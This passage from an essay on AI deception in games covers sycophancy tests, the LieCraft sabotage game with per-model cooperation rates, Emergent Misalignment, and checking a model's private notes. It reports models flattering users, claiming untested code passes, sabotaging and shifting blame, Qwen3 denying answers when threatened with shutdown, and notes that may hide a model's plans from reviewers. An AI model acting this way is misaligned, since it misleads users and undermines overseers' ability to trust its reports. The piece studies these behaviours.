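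The second parallel is with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. OpenAI forbids it and holds that the factual part of an answer should not change because the user has stated an opinion. In the *Call of Cthulhu* test, GPT-5.4 waived far more of the required dice rolls when players added an irrelevant reason that sounded logical. Assistants have the same weakness, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. *SpecEval* (2025) discusses this case in examining the gap between published rules and what models do.

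This comparison is harder to make in fiction because a good game master often accepts what players add. A narrator that lets a peasant draw a pistol may be imitating improvised storytelling rather than deferring to the user. The dice test avoids most of this problem because its questions are about a rule, not about what happens next in a story. Even so, a model that defers to the user about dice may not do so about medicine.

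A language model can say what suits its role instead of what it represents as true. When hosting Hangman, it might say "I've thought of a word" because that is what a host would say. An assistant might likewise write "I've run the tests and they all pass" without having run anything, because a helpful programmer would say that. Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as playing a role even when they act as ordinary assistants. If that is right, the same process produces both statements.

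To show that a model says one thing and represents another, researchers need a way to find out what it represents. This is easy with Iris, because the author put the truth in the context and a developer can ask the model, outside the story, who killed Mr Hale. If it names Iris, her denial was part of the role. For a question about the real world, the prompt doesn't contain the answer, so a wrong answer may be what the model learned. Researchers found the secret word inside most of the "Taboo" models, but training had put it there, and finding a word in a network is much easier than finding out whether the network treats a statement as true.

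A developer can often tell which of the three has happened by finding which change corrects the answer. Suppose Tom says again that the body was in the library. If he gets it right when the game repeats the location just before the question, the model had lost track of the fact. If he gets it right when the detective stops insisting on the library, the model was giving in to the detective. If the model gives the right location when it answers out of character, the role produced the error, perhaps because bodies in detective stories are so often found in libraries.

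### Does lying in a game predict lying elsewhere?

Most hidden-role games assign players the role of liar, so they can't show whether a model would choose it. In *LieCraft*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) built a card game that lets the model choose. Five players go through three missions. At the start of each mission, every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator, who helps the mission, or a defector, who sabotages it for extra points. Only defectors learn the other players' roles.

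A mission has up to five events. In each event, the players pass around a hand of cards and each player secretly plays one. The game shuffles the five cards before showing them, so nobody can see who played what. The players then talk and vote on whether to continue. At the end of the mission, the cooperators can accuse one player by majority vote. A lone defector earns the sabotage bonus by playing three harmful cards without being caught. Even five cooperators who play as well as possible have about a 9% chance of producing three harmful cards, so the defector can blame bad luck.

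The rules also come in ten settings. One is a fantasy quest, and others include a hospital, an insurance company and a police force. In the hospital, the defector secretly favors some patients over others. Twelve models played more than a thousand games, and the table shows how often five of the models chose to cooperate. The realistic column averages the published rates for eight settings. It leaves out the criminal gang setting, where the roles are morally reversed because a "defector" is helping the police.

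| Model | Fantasy quest | Eight realistic settings | All ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | Over 99% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 94% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 87% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 55% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 21% | 20% |

Scholars of games use the term "magic circle" for a space in which ordinary social rules don't apply. Olson and colleagues criticize earlier tests because a model that recognizes a game may behave in ways it wouldn't elsewhere. In their own results, nine of the twelve models cooperated less in the fantasy quest than in the realistic settings, so for most of them, a test that looks like a game would exaggerate how readily they deceive. The two Gemma models did the opposite, and Llama 3.3 hardly changed. The realistic settings don't fully avoid this problem either, since a hospital with cards, missions and points still looks like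 a game.

A model that rarely chooses to deceive may still be good at it. In LieCraft, Claude chose the defector's role least often but was the most successful saboteur, winning nearly half of its games in that role. Models that were better at identifying defectors also tended to be better at sabotage. Defectors mostly deceived by steering the group or shifting blame onto others. By GPT-4o's classification of their statements, outright falsehoods were rare, and Claude's successful deceptions included none. Skill at LieCraft therefore doesn't show that a model could maintain the false alibi Iris needs.

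Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models are willing to act unethically. The obvious objection is that a model playing a liar is following instructions. People don't call an actor dishonest for playing Iago, and LieCraft's rules offer the defector's role as a legitimate, rewarded choice.

One reply is that the rules alone don't explain the models' choices, since Gemini cooperated 20% of the time and Claude 95% when given the same choice under the same rules. The size of the reward doesn't seem to explain much either, since multiplying all the rewards by ten made little difference to most of the open models. The models therefore differ in some disposition, but they might only differ in how they think a card game should be played. Finding out would require comparing these choices with how often the same models deceive people outside games, which LieCraft doesn't do.

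The reply is stronger when a model breaks the rules of its own game. Qwen3 broke the rules of twenty questions by denying every object when threatened with shutdown. The model in the Hale mystery would fail in a comparable way if it told the game engine that the detective had never found the tailor's label, to protect Iris's alibi. Iris's permission to lie to the detective doesn't allow the model to lie to the engine.

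OpenAI has tried to make models' behavior depend less on whether they think a situation is real. According to Mowshowitz, the current *Model Spec* directs models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise.

Training a model to lie well as Iris might also make it lie more as an assistant. LieCraft doesn't test this, because Olson and colleagues deliberately left out training tools to avoid producing better deceivers. Research on other kinds of training suggests that the effect may depend on what the model learns about the situation. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws that it didn't mention to the user. The model then gave harmful and deceptive answers to some questions unrelated to code. Training on the same kind of code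 didn't have this effect when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a security class. By analogy, a model trained on stories clearly marked as fiction may be safer than one trained on the same lies without that label.

The second study shows an effect in the other direction. One method of training models out of deception also ruined their ability to keep harmless secrets, while another mostly preserved it. So role-play and ordinary honesty are connected in at least some models, but developers can partly separate them.

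### What readable notes would let a developer check

In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, started the Visible Thoughts Project to collect text adventures in the style of *AI Dungeon*, with the narrator's thoughts written out beside each step. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten adventures of about a thousand steps, and a further $1 million for a hundred more. MIRI wanted to train a language model on them and test whether a model that wrote out its thoughts as readable text would be easier to understand.

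MIRI doesn't appear to have published a model trained on the adventures. Within a few months, researchers at Google had shown that a few worked examples in the prompt could get large models to write out their reasoning. Companies later trained models to do this routinely, so written reasoning became common without the purchased stories. But OpenAI said in 2025 that it hides this reasoning from users and developers, though it sometimes shows a summary, partly because the reasoning may contain material that breaks OpenAI's rules and partly for competitive reasons.

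A studio can get around this by having the model keep separate notes that the studio's own software stores. Baldelli and colleagues divided theirs into goals and plans, important facts, and current inferences. Before the detective's next question, Iris's notes might look like this:

- Goals and plans: keep him away from the subject of the coat.
- Important facts: I killed Mr Hale at nine. I have told the detective that I was in my office from eight until ten.
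- Current inferences: he suspects Tom.

With these notes, a developer can check that the murderer was chosen before the questioning began and that Iris's replies match her cover story. The developer can also tell her lies from the model's mistakes. If she says she was in the office, the lie was planned, because the notes contain both the truth and that false account. A claim that she was counting linen would be the model's mistake, since it matches neither account in the notes.

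A reviewer can't tell from the notes whether they are complete. A model might decide to frame Ruth without writing this down, and if training rewards notes that look good to a reviewer, it may learn to leave such things out. A reviewer also can't tell whether the model used the notes. Models with private notes still failed some games of Hangman, so what a model tells the player can differ from what it writes for itself.

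By editing a model's notes, a developer can partly test whether its answers depend on them. In Hangman, the software could replace the secret word in the notes with another that fits the board, then ask the model to reveal its word. If the model gives the new word, the notes control that answer. If it gives the old word, which appears nowhere in the conversation, the word must have come from somewhere the developer can't read.
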